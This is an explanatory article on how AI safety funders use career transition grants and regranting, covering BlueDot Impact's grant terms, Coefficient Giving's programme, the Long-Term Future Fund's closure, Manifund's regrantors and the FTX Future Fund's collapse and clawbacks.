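# Career transition grants and regranting in AI safety: how they work, what they yield, and the risks of fast growth

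## What are career transition grants and regranting, and how did they arise?

Philanthropic funders use career transition grants and regranting to bring people and new projects into AI safety. The field aims to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems, whether from accidents, misuse, or systems acting against the wishes of the people running them. It includes technical research, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, and governance work on laws, standards and the rules that AI companies set for themselves.

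A career transition grant pays one person to spend a set period moving into AI safety work full-time. An early example appears in the *April 2020* (2020) list of grants from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a donor-supported fund that specialised in small grants to individuals and new projects. Tushant Jha received $40,000 to work on long-term strategy and AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend), and the stated purpose included "up-skilling and career transition towards that goal". Funders also speak of upskilling grants, which are usually smaller or come earlier, and pay for study or practice without requiring a finished piece of work.

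A fellowship runs for a fixed term, selects a cohort, and gives its members a stipend, a mentor and usually a place to work. Holders of transition grants have none of this structure unless they arrange it themselves. One prominent fellowship is ML Alignment Theory Scholars (MATS), which in 2022 was a seminar and independent research programme with talks, workshops and mentors. It already had support that year from Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. For summer 2025, according to a Longterm Wiki listing, MATS offered ten weeks in Berkeley or London with mentorship, housing and computing power. Some fellowships are also used to recruit staff. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, offers an AI governance fellowship that pays $1,200 a week for eight weeks of supervised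 work and, according to its Granted AI entry, aims to find full-time hires.

In regranting, a donor or fund gives budgets to chosen individuals, called regrantors, who usually hold another job in the field and decide for themselves which grants to make. The FTX Future Fund, which drew on the fortune behind the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, ran a regranting scheme in 2022, and the funding platform Manifund has run one since 2023. A similar but smaller arrangement dates from 2018, when Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $150,000 for stipends to people retraining for AI safety, and one MIRI employee, Buck Shlegeris, chose the recipients. Regranting and career transition grants therefore overlap, because someone with a delegated budget can spend some or all of it on career transitions.

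### Why funders pay individuals

A software engineer with rent to pay cannot easily take six months without a salary to learn a new field. MIRI gave this as the reason for its 2018 stipends, which it hoped would make it easier for sympathetic programmers to leave their jobs. Organisations also seldom hire people who have no relevant work to show, and a full-time job elsewhere leaves little time to produce any. A few paid months can solve both problems, provided the person produces work that an employer can inspect.

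People already in the field can need funding too. When the LTFF gave $30,000 to Tegan McCaslin, who had recently left the research group AI Impacts, the fund manager Oliver Habryka argued that years of scarce funding had kept salaries low, so researchers whose jobs did not work out had few savings. He said they quickly go into "emergency mode" and take whatever pays soonest. He also thought it cheaper to help a known researcher find the right place than to start with an outsider, who would need a few years to understand the community and earn its trust. This second argument somewhat weakens the case for transition grants to newcomers, which the LTFF also made. EA Funds, which housed the LTFF, adds that applicants who cannot get money soon enough may settle for a PhD or a secure job that does less good.

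Besides these practical reasons, there is a more general one, the multiplier argument. Asya Bergal, who works on capacity building (increasing the number and ability of people in the field) at Coefficient Giving, compares two ways a person can use a little time. They can do direct work, meaning the research or policy itself, or get an equally talented friend into direct work for the rest of the friend's life. The second option almost doubles what the person achieves.

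If a career lasts 30 years, someone who does research throughout contributes 30 years of it. Someone who spends one of those years bringing in a friend contributes 29, and the friend adds another 30, for a total of 59.

Bergal states that this depends on two premises: how good the forgone direct work would have been, and how easy it is to persuade people of similar talent. Suppose the year of effort succeeds with probability *p*. The expected gain is then 30*p* years of work for one year spent, so recruiting comes out ahead whenever *p* is above one in thirty. This threshold is low, but it rises quickly if the recruiter's work is more valuable than the friend's. If a year of the recruiter's own research is worth five of the friend's, the chance of success has to exceed one in six. Recruiting a friend who would have joined anyway adds nothing to the total.

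Most of Bergal's evidence concerns persuasion. Her team surveyed people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, in 2020 and again in 2023. In the second survey 60% of respondents, without prompting, put a programme or organisation that the team was funding among the four most important influences on their careers. University groups came up most often, in 25% of the 329 answers, then the careers advice service 80,000 Hours with 20% and effective altruism conferences with 12%. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers, and much of the AI safety field grew up around it.)

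The survey reached people who were already in the field or close to it, so it cannot show how many others went to the same conferences and did not change careers. Nearly all the entries near the top of the list are groups, advice services, events or authors. Only 4% of respondents named Open Philanthropy and 2% the FTX Future Fund. Some of the programmes higher up pay for people's travel or time, but on the whole the answers are much stronger evidence that outside efforts change careers than that stipends do.

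Bergal says she has no rigorous way to compare capacity-building with the direct work people give up to do it, so she relies on judgement. She thinks many of the people that larger technical and policy organisations are now hiring at the margin could found or help lead a capacity-building organisation, and would do more good that way. Her team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, so she is arguing for her own line of work. Several people outside it told her they agreed. One, who had held a career development grant from Coefficient Giving, thought they would probably have entered AI governance eventually, but that the grant and a fellowship had made them useful much sooner. If that is typical, a grant adds months or years of useful work, which is much less than a whole extra career.

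### The size of the field

Stephen McAleese estimated that AI safety had about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022, 300 of them in technical research. (A full-time equivalent is one person working full-time, or two working half-time.) His estimate for September 2025 was about 1,100, with roughly 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, governance, advocacy and similar work. For the 2025 figure, he used an AI research tool to find 70 technical and 45 non-technical organisations, then looked at their websites and estimated the staff of each. He also fitted a curve to the technical figures, which grows by 21% a year. If that rate held, around 750 people would be doing technical work by autumn 2026.

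McAleese agreed, when critics pressed him, that these counts cover only people at organisations with an AI safety label or something close to it. They leave out university researchers who do the same work without the label and Chinese institutes he had not come across. The 2025 list of governance staff includes OpenAI and Google DeepMind but not Anthropic. He also overcounted in places. He included 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, where a member of staff guessed that perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant, and the technical list has two entries for Apart Research, one with 10 people and one with 40. His critics expected the omissions to outweigh the double counting, and they are probably right.

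The growth rate is less reliable than the total. By these figures, non-technical work grew fivefold in three years, from an estimated 100 people in 2022 to 489 in 2025. Yet 253 of the 489 work at organisations that existed by 2021, including the Centre for the Governance of AI (40) and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (20). Either these organisations expanded enormously or the 2022 estimate missed many people, and both probably happened. The technical figures, which roughly doubled, are a safer guide to how fast the field has grown.

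### From MIRI's stipends to the end of the LTFF

Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's funds, dates the retraining money for MIRI to June 2018 in its record *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program*. MIRI was then in the middle of its largest hiring push. Its summer update (MIRI, 2018) reported more than 170 applications for 30 places on a summer programme it helped to run, up from 50 applications for 20 places the year before. The retraining project was smaller and less formal. MIRI planned to free up three to six months for each recipient, took no formal applications, and told interested people to email Shlegeris, who had himself come to MIRI from software engineering. By September he had made two grants.

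He later reported a third grant. He had met all three recipients through MIRI's recruiting, and was looking for people who were already mostly sure they wanted to work on AI safety, or who at least wanted to spend a few months arguing about it. Two had finished by then, and both had replicated several papers in deep reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. One then got a job in AI safety, and the other took a job in data science and hoped to move into AI safety later. Two people are too few to give a success rate, especially since the grantmaker already knew them, but the design has lasted. The grantee gets a few months of pay, completes a technical exercise that produces something to show, and then looks for a job.

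At the LTFF, the change came with new managers. One of the last grants that Nick Beckstead, its first administrator, recommended before he left in 2018 was $489,000 to MIRI. The new team opened a public application round, and the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) report lists 21 grants worth $875,150. Three organisations received $250,000 of that as unrestricted support. The other 18 grants paid for research, workshops, videos and study, and went to named people, a few of whom were acting for small groups.

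The smallest grant, $10,000, went to Orpheus Lummis for "upskilling in contemporary AI techniques, deep RL, and AI safety" before a PhD in machine learning. Lummis planned to work through the standard textbooks, write well-known reinforcement learning algorithms from scratch, join an AI safety reading group in Montreal, and start a public index of papers. Habryka recommended the grant, but he felt less confident about it than about any of his other recommendations that round. He did not know Lummis well and had not had time to look into the favourable reviews he had heard. He recommended it partly because the cost and the chance of harm were low, and partly because he thought a student who goes straight into a conventional machine learning career may begin making AI systems more capable before having thought about whether that is wise. He thought some paid months of reading might prevent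 this.

The reasoning that small grants need only light checks, because each one is small, has reappeared in various forms ever since. It makes sense for a single grant of $10,000, but less obviously for several hundred of them.

Other grants followed the same pattern. Later in the year, the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) report recorded $23,000 to Stag Lynn to spend a year improving various technical skills, with AI safety as the goal. In the spring round, a proposed $20,000 grant to Lauren Lee had run into a problem that would recur. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which was legally responsible for the fund's grants, declined to approve it because the request did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals. The fund's managers recommended a revised version, but the Centre judged it outside the fund's scope, and a private donor paid instead.

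Larger funders took up the practice. Open Philanthropy recommended $6,725,013 between 2022 and 2024 for individuals' career development and transition plans. That money covered careers aimed at reducing any global catastrophic risk or otherwise improving the long-term future, so the amount that went to AI safety is smaller, but unknown. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation known for its AI safety courses, now also gives grants to some people to make the career change its courses recommend.

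By then the LTFF was no longer the only funder of this kind. In August 2026 its managers announced that they were closing it. Since 2017 it had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of a little over $40,000 each. These grants funded research projects and new organisations as well as career changes.

The Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives the reasons for closing the fund, but warns that other managers might not share all of them. When the fund began, few others made grants in AI safety, but several now run high-volume programmes, including for career transitions. The managers also had other work that they thought was more valuable. Habryka, for example, had started Lightcone Commons, a platform on which evaluators rank projects and donors choose which evaluators to follow. There were also legal difficulties.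 Many of the grants the managers had most wanted to make, including grants to individuals, to for-profit companies and to work close to policy, took disproportionate time and created disproportionate risk for the fund's host, the Centre for Effective Altruism. The fund's lead had begun to adjust what he would consider funding to suit the Centre. He called this a reasonable tradeoff for the Centre to make, but no longer wanted to make it himself.

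One of the reasons, a more contentious one, concerns what makes a good grantmaker. The LTFF relied on people who made grants part-time and spent most of their time doing the kind of work they funded. Its outgoing managers still think that full-time grantmakers struggle to develop deep views of the field, and that spending billions well depends more on noticing what everybody else has overlooked than on having enough hours to evaluate applications. In spring 2026, Coefficient Giving's recruiters told prospective staff nearly the opposite, that one fewer grantmaker usually means millions of dollars sit in an account for another year. The two views can be partly reconciled, since the recruiters also want people who will spot gaps and look for founders to fill them. But a shortage of hours is bound to matter more to a funder with a billion dollars to grant each year than it did to the LTFF, which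 granted $35 million in nine years.

The managers chose to retire the LTFF's name along with the fund because they thought its record reflected particular people's judgement and a new team should not inherit it. About $2.8 million of the remaining money was to go to existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons. About $0.9 million more would seed a successor at EA Funds, the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time head and will continue making small grants to individuals.

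### The money on its way

Coefficient Giving expects to make about $1 billion of AI grants in 2026 with Good Ventures' money alone. At that rate, it gives away roughly as much in two weeks as the LTFF did in its entire history. It also advises dozens of other donors, some of whom have billions to give.

The forecasts for the years after that are larger. Nan Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, estimated that AI wealth would add between $37 billion and $100 billion a year to what donors intend to spend. Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, calls the calculation napkin math. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, which at a valuation of $850 billion comes to about $220 billion. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth; if they hold 13% of a company worth $900 billion, that adds about $90 billion. Anthropic's employees,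 whose donations the company has matched generously, add another $60 billion, for a total of $370 billion. Spending a tenth of it each year gives $37 billion. The upper figure assumes that both companies double in value and that donors spend 15% a year, which comes to $111 billion rather than $100 billion.

Total charitable giving in the United States is around $600 billion a year, so even the lower estimate would be a noticeable addition. That estimate covers what donors intend to give to all causes, from medical research to global poverty. Ransohoff expects the new donors to care about how the arrival of advanced AI goes, but her total does not include a separate figure for AI safety.

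Two experts on philanthropy, Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, and Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, discussed the figures in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* in July 2026. Berger found the orders of magnitude reasonable and a spending rate of 10% plausible. He objected to the false precision, because the figures depend on the share prices of two volatile companies and nobody knows how fast an unprecedented surge would arrive. Reich thought the estimate might be far too high. He said that in earlier waves of new wealth, the rich gave away only 1% to 1.5% a year, even after well-publicised efforts. Applied to $370 billion, that would yield about $4 billion to $6 billion. The comparison is a little unfair to Ransohoff, because much of her total already belongs to a foundation or is pledged. Reich counters that pledged money can sit for a long time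 in a donor-advised fund, an account that gives the donor an immediate tax deduction and sets no deadline for passing the money on. Berger believed that such accounts pay out around 20% a year on average. Reich replied that the industry does not publish figures for individual funds, so some may pay out nothing for decades.

Reich also thinks the estimate could be much too low because of what these donors believe about AI. People who expect AI to transform the world within ten or twenty years have little reason to save their money for later. If they act on that belief, they will spend quickly and put a good part of the money toward making that transformation safe.

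The sums involved have since grown. In October 2026 Anthropic announced a public benefit fund that will hold 5% of its shares. eNCA's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) reported that this stake would be worth about $70 billion at the roughly $1.4 trillion valuation the company was seeking in mid-November. Anthropic says that about a fifth of its stock is dedicated to public benefit, counting the fund, the founders' pledges and the matching of employees' gifts. At the same valuation, that fifth would be worth about $280 billion, compared with the $150 billion that Ransohoff had allowed for Anthropic's founders and staff in May.

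According to Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Anthropic says that its safety research will mostly stay inside the company and that the fund is for other kinds of giving, possibly including work on AI's effect on jobs. The $280 billion should therefore not be counted as money for AI safety. Because the fund will be a company wholly owned by Anthropic rather than a private foundation, it will have no legal duty to pay out a minimum each year or publish its tax returns. Personal donations from Anthropic's founders and employees look more promising for the field, since many of these people have close ties to effective altruism. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* named Coefficient Giving, a favourite of Anthropic executives, and the OpenAI Foundation as the two main channels for the new wealth. Berger, Coefficient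 Giving's CEO, expects well under half of the money to follow the advice of organisations like his.

Even a small fraction would be a lot for a field of this size. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion for 2026 is already about $900,000 per person in McAleese's 2025 count. That figure doesn't represent what people earn, because grants also pay for computing power, offices and events, and some go to people he did not count. But a lack of money no longer holds up most of these plans. EA Funds now argues that the shortage is of organisations, and Coefficient Giving has closed one of its open calls for proposals to give its staff more time to look for founders.

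## How does a career transition grant work, from application to follow-up?

BlueDot Impact, founded in 2022, started making grants in 2026, according to an early edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. In March, BlueDot's *The Bridge* described a plan for selective career transition grants to people with a strong track record who were ready to leave their careers. Staff were still working out how to choose recipients. By November, BlueDot had awarded 84 of these grants, totaling $5.3 million, an average of about $63,000 each. The grants cover biosecurity as well as AI safety, so the total for AI safety alone is probably lower.

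### From the form to the final report

Suppose a software engineer wants a grant to spend six months moving into testing AI models for dangerous abilities. Under the terms in BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants*, she first fills out a form, which takes about 45 minutes. She describes what she has done recently, links to her best work, proposes a budget and sets milestones, which can be finished pieces of work, tests of an idea or decision dates. She also explains how the work could eventually make a catastrophe less likely (funders call this a theory of change).

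The applicant needs to show that she is already active, through research, writing, organising or strong work in another field, because wanting to enter AI safety is not enough. She doesn't need a background in AI safety or a settled career plan.

Staff first check that the applicant has applied for the right kind of grant. They can redirect her if she mainly wants to found a project or needs less than $20,000. If her application looks promising, they may study a work sample, send a question, consult an expert or contact a reference, but only when what they learn could change their decision. This saves everyone time, but it means some applicants get a much closer look than others.

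BlueDot then interviews selected applicants about anything still unclear in their plan, their reasoning or their ability to carry out the plan. If BlueDot approves the grant, it agrees with the applicant on the amount, the duration and any milestones. A decision takes about two weeks.

From then on she works on her transition full-time and cannot keep a part-time job. Every week she sends a short update on what she produced, what she learned, how her thinking changed and how she is doing against her milestones. She also checks in regularly with a contact at BlueDot, and together they decide whether to continue, change or narrow the plan. At the end of the grant she writes a short report, and BlueDot may ask for another later.

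If she finds a full-time job during the grant, she returns the unspent money. For example, if she received $60,000 for six months, spent it evenly, and found a job after two months, she would return about $40,000. Grantees who find jobs soonest therefore cost BlueDot the least, and it may end up spending less than the $5.3 million it has awarded. BlueDot relies on grantees to report their new jobs.

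The money is legally a fellowship grant, not a salary, so she is not BlueDot's employee and has to handle her own tax. BlueDot, a British organisation, cannot send money to 23 countries and territories, including India and China.

The April version of BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* described a looser process, with a proposal of one or two pages, usually a call, and a check-in every three months. Applicants had to come from BlueDot's own network of course participants, alumni, facilitators and active community members. BlueDot has since opened the grants to outsiders, which probably explains much of the extra procedure, because staff need samples and references to assess people they haven't already watched work through a course.

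### Four kinds of grant

Career transition grants are one of the four kinds in BlueDot's *Grants*, and they take the largest share of the money.

| Grant | What it pays for | Size | Awarded by November 2026 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid | A project, an event or a test of an idea | Up to $20,000 | $4.3 million in 1,359 grants | $3,200 |
| Career transition | A full-time move into the field | $20,000–$200,000 | $5.3 million in 84 grants | $63,000 |
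| Media | Journalists, writers and creators covering AI and biological risks | $20,000–$200,000 | $803,000 in 11 grants | $73,000 |
| Seed | The first 6–12 months of a new project or organisation | $20,000–$200,000 | $1.5 million in 19 grants | $79,000 |

Career transition grants account for 6% of the awards but 45% of the money, while Rapid Grants account for 92% of the awards and 36% of the money.

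BlueDot at first limited its Rapid Grants to current participants and facilitators on its courses, and typically would not pay people for their own time. It reported that the first 77 grants totaled just over $50,000, or around $650 each. Most paid for computing power and access to commercial AI models, so that people could run tests, train small models or repeat published safety research. Staff thought some of the best grants had gone to other things, and BlueDot soon widened the scope and raised the limit to $10,000.

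BlueDot now offers Rapid Grants of up to $20,000, which can cover time and living costs (*Rapid Grants*). The form takes about 15 minutes to complete, and a decision takes about five days. The grantee receives a lump sum and sends a short report within 60 days of finishing. The largest Rapid Grants can now serve as small upskilling grants.

A person could plausibly take a course, get a few hundred dollars to run an experiment, use the result as a work sample for a career transition grant, and apply for a Seed Grant if the work grows into an organisation. BlueDot doesn't require this path, and people who haven't taken its courses can apply for any of its grants, but it says that members of its community or the wider field are more likely to receive a Rapid Grant. In September 2026 BlueDot was also recruiting someone to run a technical project course. According to a summary on Effective Altruism's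 *Opportunities Board*, the job included advising the best participants one to one and offering them career transition grants.

This path lets BlueDot see how people work before it commits large sums. But the same organisation teaches, judges and funds people at every step, so if it misjudges someone early on, that person may never produce the work they would need to show later.

### Coefficient Giving's programme and its move to BlueDot

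Coefficient Giving had an older and broader programme, which launched in 2020 mainly to pay for graduate study. The funder, then called Open Philanthropy, later opened it explicitly to people further into their careers and to many other activities, though it still expected a large share of the grants to be for degrees.

Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* came to list law school, unpaid internships, professional certificates, sabbaticals for professors and months of independent study. One grant helped Alexandra Souly, a software engineer at Microsoft, take a master's degree in machine learning. Another supported Robi Rahman through four months of part-time study and internships. BlueDot would probably have turned both down under its current terms, because it requires full-time work and generally does not fund degrees.

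| | BlueDot, November 2026 | Coefficient Giving, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees | Generally not | Yes |
| Time to decide | About two weeks | Six weeks, as a target |
| Documents | Form with recent evidence, work samples, milestones, theory of change and budget | Proposal and personal statement (250 words each), half-page budget, two-page CV, any university transcripts |
| Interview | For selected applicants | Brief, in some cases |
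| Test of need | The grant must improve the person's path | The person cannot find enough suitable money elsewhere |
| Other income | Return what is left after taking a job | Report it; the funder may change the grant |
| Location | Excludes 23 countries and territories | Any country |

BlueDot avoids funding degrees because it thinks that, for most people, a master's or PhD is not the most direct way into useful work. This reasoning is more convincing for a software engineer than for someone who wants to work in government, where jobs may require a law or policy degree. Degrees also tie up money for much longer. Mathieu Putz, who worked on the programme at Open Philanthropy, said that most of its grants lasted less than a year and that PhDs were the main exception. Grants were one-off by default, and staff sometimes told independent researchers not to expect a renewal.

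The application documents also suit different people. A student with good marks but no research could make a reasonable case to Coefficient Giving with a transcript and 500 words. BlueDot accepts other evidence from applicants without a work sample, but its process favours people who have already made something.

The most important difference is the test of need. Coefficient Giving looked for people who could not otherwise find enough funding, or whose other funding came with serious restrictions, such as heavy teaching duties during a PhD. It warned that it might reject promising applicants who had equivalent support. BlueDot considers what its money would change, which could be the timing, focus, ambition or quality of the transition, or how likely it is to happen at all. It does not require that the move be impossible without its help.

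A strict test keeps a funder from paying for what someone else would have funded, and directs money to people without savings or a generous university. But it also discourages strong candidates, who tend to have other offers, and gives applicants a reason to avoid seeking other money or to understate what they have. Some people will pass the test because other funders rejected them.

BlueDot's looser test avoids most of that. A well-paid engineer can admit that she would probably make the move in two years anyway and ask for money to do it now. More good people will apply, and they can be more candid. But more of the money will go to people who would have entered the field regardless, because applicants can easily claim that a grant would let them start sooner, and that claim is hard to check.

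The two tests overlap in practice. Bryce Cai, whom Coefficient Giving funded to move into technical AI safety, estimated that he would have made the move several months later without the grant. Because of that delay, he would have passed BlueDot's test too.

In May 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that it would assess applications jointly with BlueDot for several weeks but make the final decisions itself. It was still advertising the funding as its own that summer. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the programme moved to BlueDot on 4 September, and Coefficient Giving no longer takes applications for it.

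BlueDot's terms in November were narrower than those of the programme it took over. In August, a graduate in India who wanted a master's degree in machine learning could have applied to Coefficient Giving. By November, BlueDot could not send money to India and probably would not have paid for the degree anyway. One set of staff now makes decisions that two funders used to make separately, so applicants have also lost the chance of a second opinion. Manifund lists Coefficient Giving among BlueDot's donors, so the money may come from much the same place as before.

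### How much to pay

BlueDot bases the size of each grant on the person's plan and needs. The average grant of $63,000 would be a good salary for six months, but a modest one for a year in San Francisco.

A guest manager at the LTFF once said the fund was often keen to pay people 70% of what they would earn in industry to try alignment research for about six months, and could extend the support if they did well. The manager said the 30% cut was "basically to prevent grift". Someone who could earn $120,000 a year in industry would get $42,000 for six months, $18,000 less than their industry pay, so a person who only wanted the money would do better to stay in industry.

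The fund adjusted the rule for high and low earners. Someone who could make $300,000 would probably get less than 70% of that, while someone who could make $50,000 might get all of it or more. The managers also considered the local cost of living and whether the applicant had a family. These adjustments make sense if the aim is to cover what people need, but they make the grant less useful for screening applicants. The lowest earners may take no pay cut, so accepting the grant is little evidence of their motives. The highest earners, who may include the most experienced engineers, take the largest cut.

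The screen also depends on knowing what an applicant would earn without the grant. This is easy to find out for someone with a secure job, but for someone who has just lost a job or was about to quit, 70% of their old salary may be the best offer they have.

A low stipend tends to attract people who care a great deal about the work, but also people with savings, people without children and people with few other options. It deters mid-career professionals with mortgages, whom many organisations would most like to hire. A high stipend attracts those professionals but also people who mainly want the money, so the funder has to rely more on interviews and references to tell them apart. Higher stipends also mean fewer grants. For about the same total, BlueDot could pay 84 people $63,000 each or 26 people the maximum of $200,000. I expect the best level to depend on how well a funder can judge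 applicants by other means, and a funder that can't judge them well has good reason to keep stipends low.

### A grant or a fellowship

Fellowships pay at broadly similar rates. *LASR Labs Winter 2027 AI Safety Research Programme* (Kamuri, 2026) lists a stipend of £15,000 for 13 weeks of technical research in London, equivalent to £60,000 a year. MIRI's $1,200 a week comes to about $62,000 a year. Other programmes cover expenses, such as BlueDot's eight-week Deep Field Fellowship in San Francisco, which pays for flights, housing and food (BlueDot, *Programs*).

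Fellowships and transition grants differ more in the guidance that comes with the money. In the stream described in MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, fellows learn grantmaking by assessing incoming proposals and drafting part of a call for new ones, with guidance from the funder's staff. Transition grant holders get check-ins and, where BlueDot can help, introductions. These are useful, but they don't replace weekly feedback on drafts from a researcher.

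The difference also affects references. After three months, a fellow's mentor can tell an employer how the person handles a failed experiment or criticism. A grantee mainly has their work to show, plus whatever a BlueDot contact has learned from the updates. Grantees can fix this by finding a collaborator. The April terms urged them to do so and warned against spending "six months alone with a laptop".

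A career transition grant is much more flexible than a fixed programme. *Astra Fellowship 2027* (Isaac O, 2026) describes a fellowship that requires five months in Berkeley, which somebody with small children may be unable to do. Most programmes recruit once or twice a year with short application windows, as *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (cleverhack, 2026) notes, and by October 2026 many of the windows for the coming winter had already closed. BlueDot takes applications at any time. A grant may also suit an experienced lawyer or security engineer who has no use for a beginners' cohort.

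Fellowships also probably cost more per person than grants with the same stipend, because someone has to pay for the office, the staff and often the mentors' time. A grant can lead to a fellowship, and in April BlueDot suggested that people use part of the grant period to apply for fellowships.

### Which parts can grow cheaply

A funder can handle ten times as many forms with little extra work, because software can sort the answers, send reminders and collect reports. Once the checks are in place, each payment also costs less to process as volume grows, though it always costs something. In its job notice *Generalist and Longtermist Grants Associates*, Open Philanthropy said that its many small grants to people early in their careers came with "a unique set of challenges" and that it was looking for staff with experience in areas such as legal compliance and finance.

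Easy application forms create more work later in the process, because more people apply when applying takes only 45 minutes, and AI can now write a passable application in less time than that. Coefficient Giving already filters out apparently AI-generated submissions to Project Tailwind, its call for people to found new organisations. A funder that receives many fluent applications has to rely more on work samples, references and interviews, which all take time.

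Advising takes more time. Suppose half of BlueDot's 84 grantees are active at once, each weekly update takes ten minutes to read and answer, and each person has an hour-long check-in every month. That comes to about 17 hours a week, which one person can manage. Ten times as many grantees would take nearly 170 hours a week, or more than four full-time jobs, not counting interviews with new applicants.

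BlueDot may already be stretched. Manifund roughly estimates that BlueDot has the equivalent of one full-time person working on grants. If all 1,473 awards date from 2026, that person would have approved about seven every working day, not counting rejections. The estimate probably misses people who handle grants alongside other duties, but even three people would have approved more than two a day each. That pace is feasible for $600 grants for computing power, but much less so for $60,000 grants that fund a career change. In July BlueDot advertised for someone to lead the career transition grants, and the summary on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed "scalable support" and links with mentors among the duties.

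Introductions are the hardest part to expand. BlueDot can hire more advisers, but it cannot increase the number of senior researchers whom grantees want to meet, and each researcher will talk to only a limited number of newcomers.

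## How does regranting work, and what has it funded?

BlueDot's staff choose grantees and then look for senior researchers with time to meet them. Regranting gives money to people like those researchers and lets them choose the grantees. Manifund (2025) announced ten regrantors for that year's programme, including Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind; Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour; and Joel Becker of METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own.

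### From a donation to a grant

A donor can give to Manifund's programme as a whole, add to the budget of a regrantor they trust, or nominate a new regrantor. Manifund asks large donors for an extra 5% toward its costs. Its staff look for regrantors with good judgment about people, ideally five or more hours a month to spare, and contacts in places or subjects that other funders cover poorly. They mostly avoid people who already make grants or have influence with a philanthropist, since they could probably get their favourite projects funded anyway.

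In 2025 each regrantor was to have a budget of at least $100,000. Regrantors can wait for proposals to appear on Manifund's website, but Manifund prefers that they seek out people to fund. It encourages quick grants of $5,000 to $50,000 to projects that the large funders don't know about. The regrantor publicly posts a reason for the grant, then Manifund approves the project and sends the money. The process can take less than a week. Manifund is a US charity, and its regrantors can fund individuals and companies as well as nonprofits.

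Manifund gives more money to regrantors who make exciting grants. This is supposed to work like a market, in which good judges gain influence over time. But a research project can take years to show results, and Manifund sets budgets every year, so for now it mostly rewards grants that it thinks look good.

### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund tried regranting on a far larger scale in 2022. According to FTX Future Fund's *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022), it began in February with 21 people and gave most of them between $250,000 and a few million dollars to spend in about six months. By summer it had more than 100 regrantors and had set aside over $100 million for them, according to Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues' *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (2022). At least 50 more people could recommend grants but had no budget. The fund assigned these roles partly at random,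 which might have shown whether having a budget makes people better at finding grants, but the update doesn't compare the two groups.

Staff screened each recommendation for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually answered within 72 hours. They also paid regrantors based on the volume and quality of their grants. Part of the pay depended on whether the fund itself later backed a project the regrantor had started.

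By mid-June the regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million. Eleven of these were for $500,000 or more and made up $23 million of the total. Another 110 grants, each less than $50,000, added up to $2 million. More than 30 of the 168 paid for talent development or career transitions, in amounts from $1,450 to $175,000.

The largest of those went to Braden Leach, a recent law graduate. A regrantor had read his paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity full-time. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, while he still had to answer an offer from a law firm. He took the grant. Speed clearly mattered here, although the fund chose the example itself.

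Beckstead and colleagues were pleased with the results. They would not have known about most of the projects without the regrantors, but had they known, they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the grants, by value, on their own judgement. The regrantors' main contribution may therefore have been finding projects rather than judging them differently. Regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the fund's open call, not counting the regrantors' own hours. The open call had drawn over 1,700 applications and funded 69. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants, and the fund thought it was too early to say whether the new projects and people would turn out well.

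It planned a proper review for October. On 11 November FTX filed for bankruptcy, and the FTX Future Fund team resigned, warning that the fund probably could not honour many of the grants it had promised. A court later convicted FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. An anonymous source told Bloomberg News that about $90 million of promised grants would never be paid (*Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen In All Corners Of His Empire*).

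Korbinian Kettnaker had started a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge that October, counting on $158,000 from the fund for his fees and living costs. Howcroft (2023) reported in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* that the money had not arrived by November. His college gave him until the end of January to find another source, but he couldn't, and he left on 1 February.

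People who had already received their money were also at risk of losing it, because a bankrupt company's estate can try to recover payments it made shortly before it failed. A lawyer told Howcroft that about a dozen recipients of between $100,000 and $2 million had contacted him, and that many planned to wait. One student with a grant of more than $150,000 was trying to give it back.

The FTX estate tried to recover the largest donations first. Open Philanthropy's *FTX Examiner Report* quotes the court-appointed examiner, who found that the estate had recovered about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing anyone. The estate's lawyers concluded that the smallest donations would cost more to pursue than they would bring in, but Open Philanthropy knew of many people with grants under $50,000 who had received letters asking for the money. Effective Ventures, then the legal home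 of the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, settled for $26,786,503, which its *EV updates* describes as all the money it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees affected by FTX's collapse, including those who wanted to set their grant money aside for FTX's creditors. It eventually gave $753,162 to individuals among them for career transitions, according to its grant record, and more to organisations.

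The regrantors caused none of this. More than 100 people made the grant decisions, but the money still came from one fortune. Our World in Data and the research organisation MITRE had turned down Future Fund grants before the collapse, though neither would say why. Professional investors in FTX had missed the fraud, so a person leaving a job for a six-month stipend can hardly be expected to investigate the donor.

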